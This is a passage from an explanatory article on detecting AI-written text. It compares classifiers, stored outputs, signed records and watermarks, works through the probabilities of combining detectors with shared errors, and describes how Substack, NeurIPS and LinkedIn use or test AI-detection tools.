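| Classifier | No | The text resembles AI writing | New models, imitated styles, humanizers, polished human text |
| Stored outputs | Yes, by keeping and searching them | A provider's model produced a similar text at a known time | Other models, common topics, proofread drafts |
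| Signed record | Only if the provider is the signer | Who signed the text and that it is unchanged | Copying removes it; the signer may not be the author |
| Writing history | No, but the writer has to | How the text developed | Retyped AI text; often no history exists |

### Combining evidence

Two positive results are stronger evidence of AI writing than one, especially if the tools tend to make different mistakes. Suppose AI wrote 500 of 10,000 articles, and one classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the articles written by people. It flags 450 AI-written articles and 95 human-written ones, so a flagged article has about an 83% chance of being AI-written.

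The editor runs a second, equally accurate classifier on the flagged articles. If its errors were independent of the first one's, it would flag 405 of the 450 AI-written articles and about 1 of the 95 human-written ones, and the probability that an article flagged by both is AI-written would rise to 99.8%. But suppose the classifiers tend to make the same errors, so that the second also flags 30% of the human-written articles and 95% of the AI-written ones. Then 428 AI-written and 29 human-written articles remain, and the probability is only 94%. About one accusation in 16 would be wrong, compared with one in 400 if the errors were independent.

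Real classifiers share errors. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 classifiers, each with a false positive rate of 1%, 11.9% of human-written abstracts were flagged by at least one. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%, so several classifiers must often have flagged the same abstracts. All 23 had the same design, which probably increased the overlap. But Karr and colleagues found that two separate products, Pangram and GPTZero, both tend to give higher scores to text with long words and academic vocabulary.

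Detectors also often disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labeled AI-written, and GPTZero labeled 108 of them human. An editor who keeps trying detectors will often find one that gives the expected answer.

Checking several texts by the same writer gives better evidence than running several classifiers on one text. In Isley and colleagues' data, applicants submitted about five essays each. If Pangram's errors were independent, it would have flagged at least one essay for 7–13% of applicants. It actually did so for 6–12%, so the false alarms did not fall mainly on a few writers.

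A watermark detector and a classifier also work well together because their false alarms have different causes. The detector's come mostly from chance in the keyed numbers, while the classifier's come from style. If both flag an article, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. But both can correctly flag a model's translation of a person's work, so their agreement doesn't settle who the author is. Two negatives aren't independent evidence either, since one thorough rewrite can defeat both tools.

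If the classifier flags the article and the watermark detector doesn't, the negative result only slightly lowers the probability that AI wrote the article. In the earlier example, where 15% of AI-written pages had a detectable mark, a probability of 98% would fall by less than half a percentage point.

Puccetti warns that adding a signed record to a watermark doesn't stop people from changing what a marked text claims, because they can delete the record first.

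### What platforms do in practice

Readers of the newsletter platform Substack can use the classifier Pangram to scan any post published since the afternoon of 21 July 2026, McPhee (2026) reports in *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*. According to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*, the feature also covers notes and comments, works only on text longer than 100 words, and shows the result only to the person who ran the scan.

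Substack writers can scan their drafts, report a result they think is wrong and add a statement called "How I make this". Substack quotes one writer who uses AI as an editor because English is not their first language, and another who dictates for 10 to 15 minutes and then drafts with a model. Nobody verifies these statements, but they give readers context that a percentage can't. After complaints, Substack also let writers turn off scanning for a post without scanning it first.

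404 Media reports that the ghostwriter Alice Lemee told followers a single false accusation could damage a writer's reputation almost irreversibly. Showing the result privately reduces that risk only a little, because a reader can post a screenshot. Other critics expect the tool to stop working as writers scan their drafts and revise them until they pass.

Academic publishers' use of classifiers has more serious consequences. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran Pangram on every submission to its 2026 position paper track and rejected 178 (18.4%) without review. If Pangram's false positive rate was as low on these submissions as on the old abstracts, it probably flagged few or no papers written without AI. But that rate doesn't show how many of the 178 presented their authors' own arguments in English polished by AI.

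LinkedIn relies on its users' judgment instead, and Axios reports that it is testing a button labeled "seems like AI slop".

It is not known whether any large platform checks for text watermarks. A platform would need access to each provider's detector, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's list of eligible applicants includes social media companies that want to check their users' posts. A platform can use Pangram without a model provider's permission, which makes it much easier to adopt.
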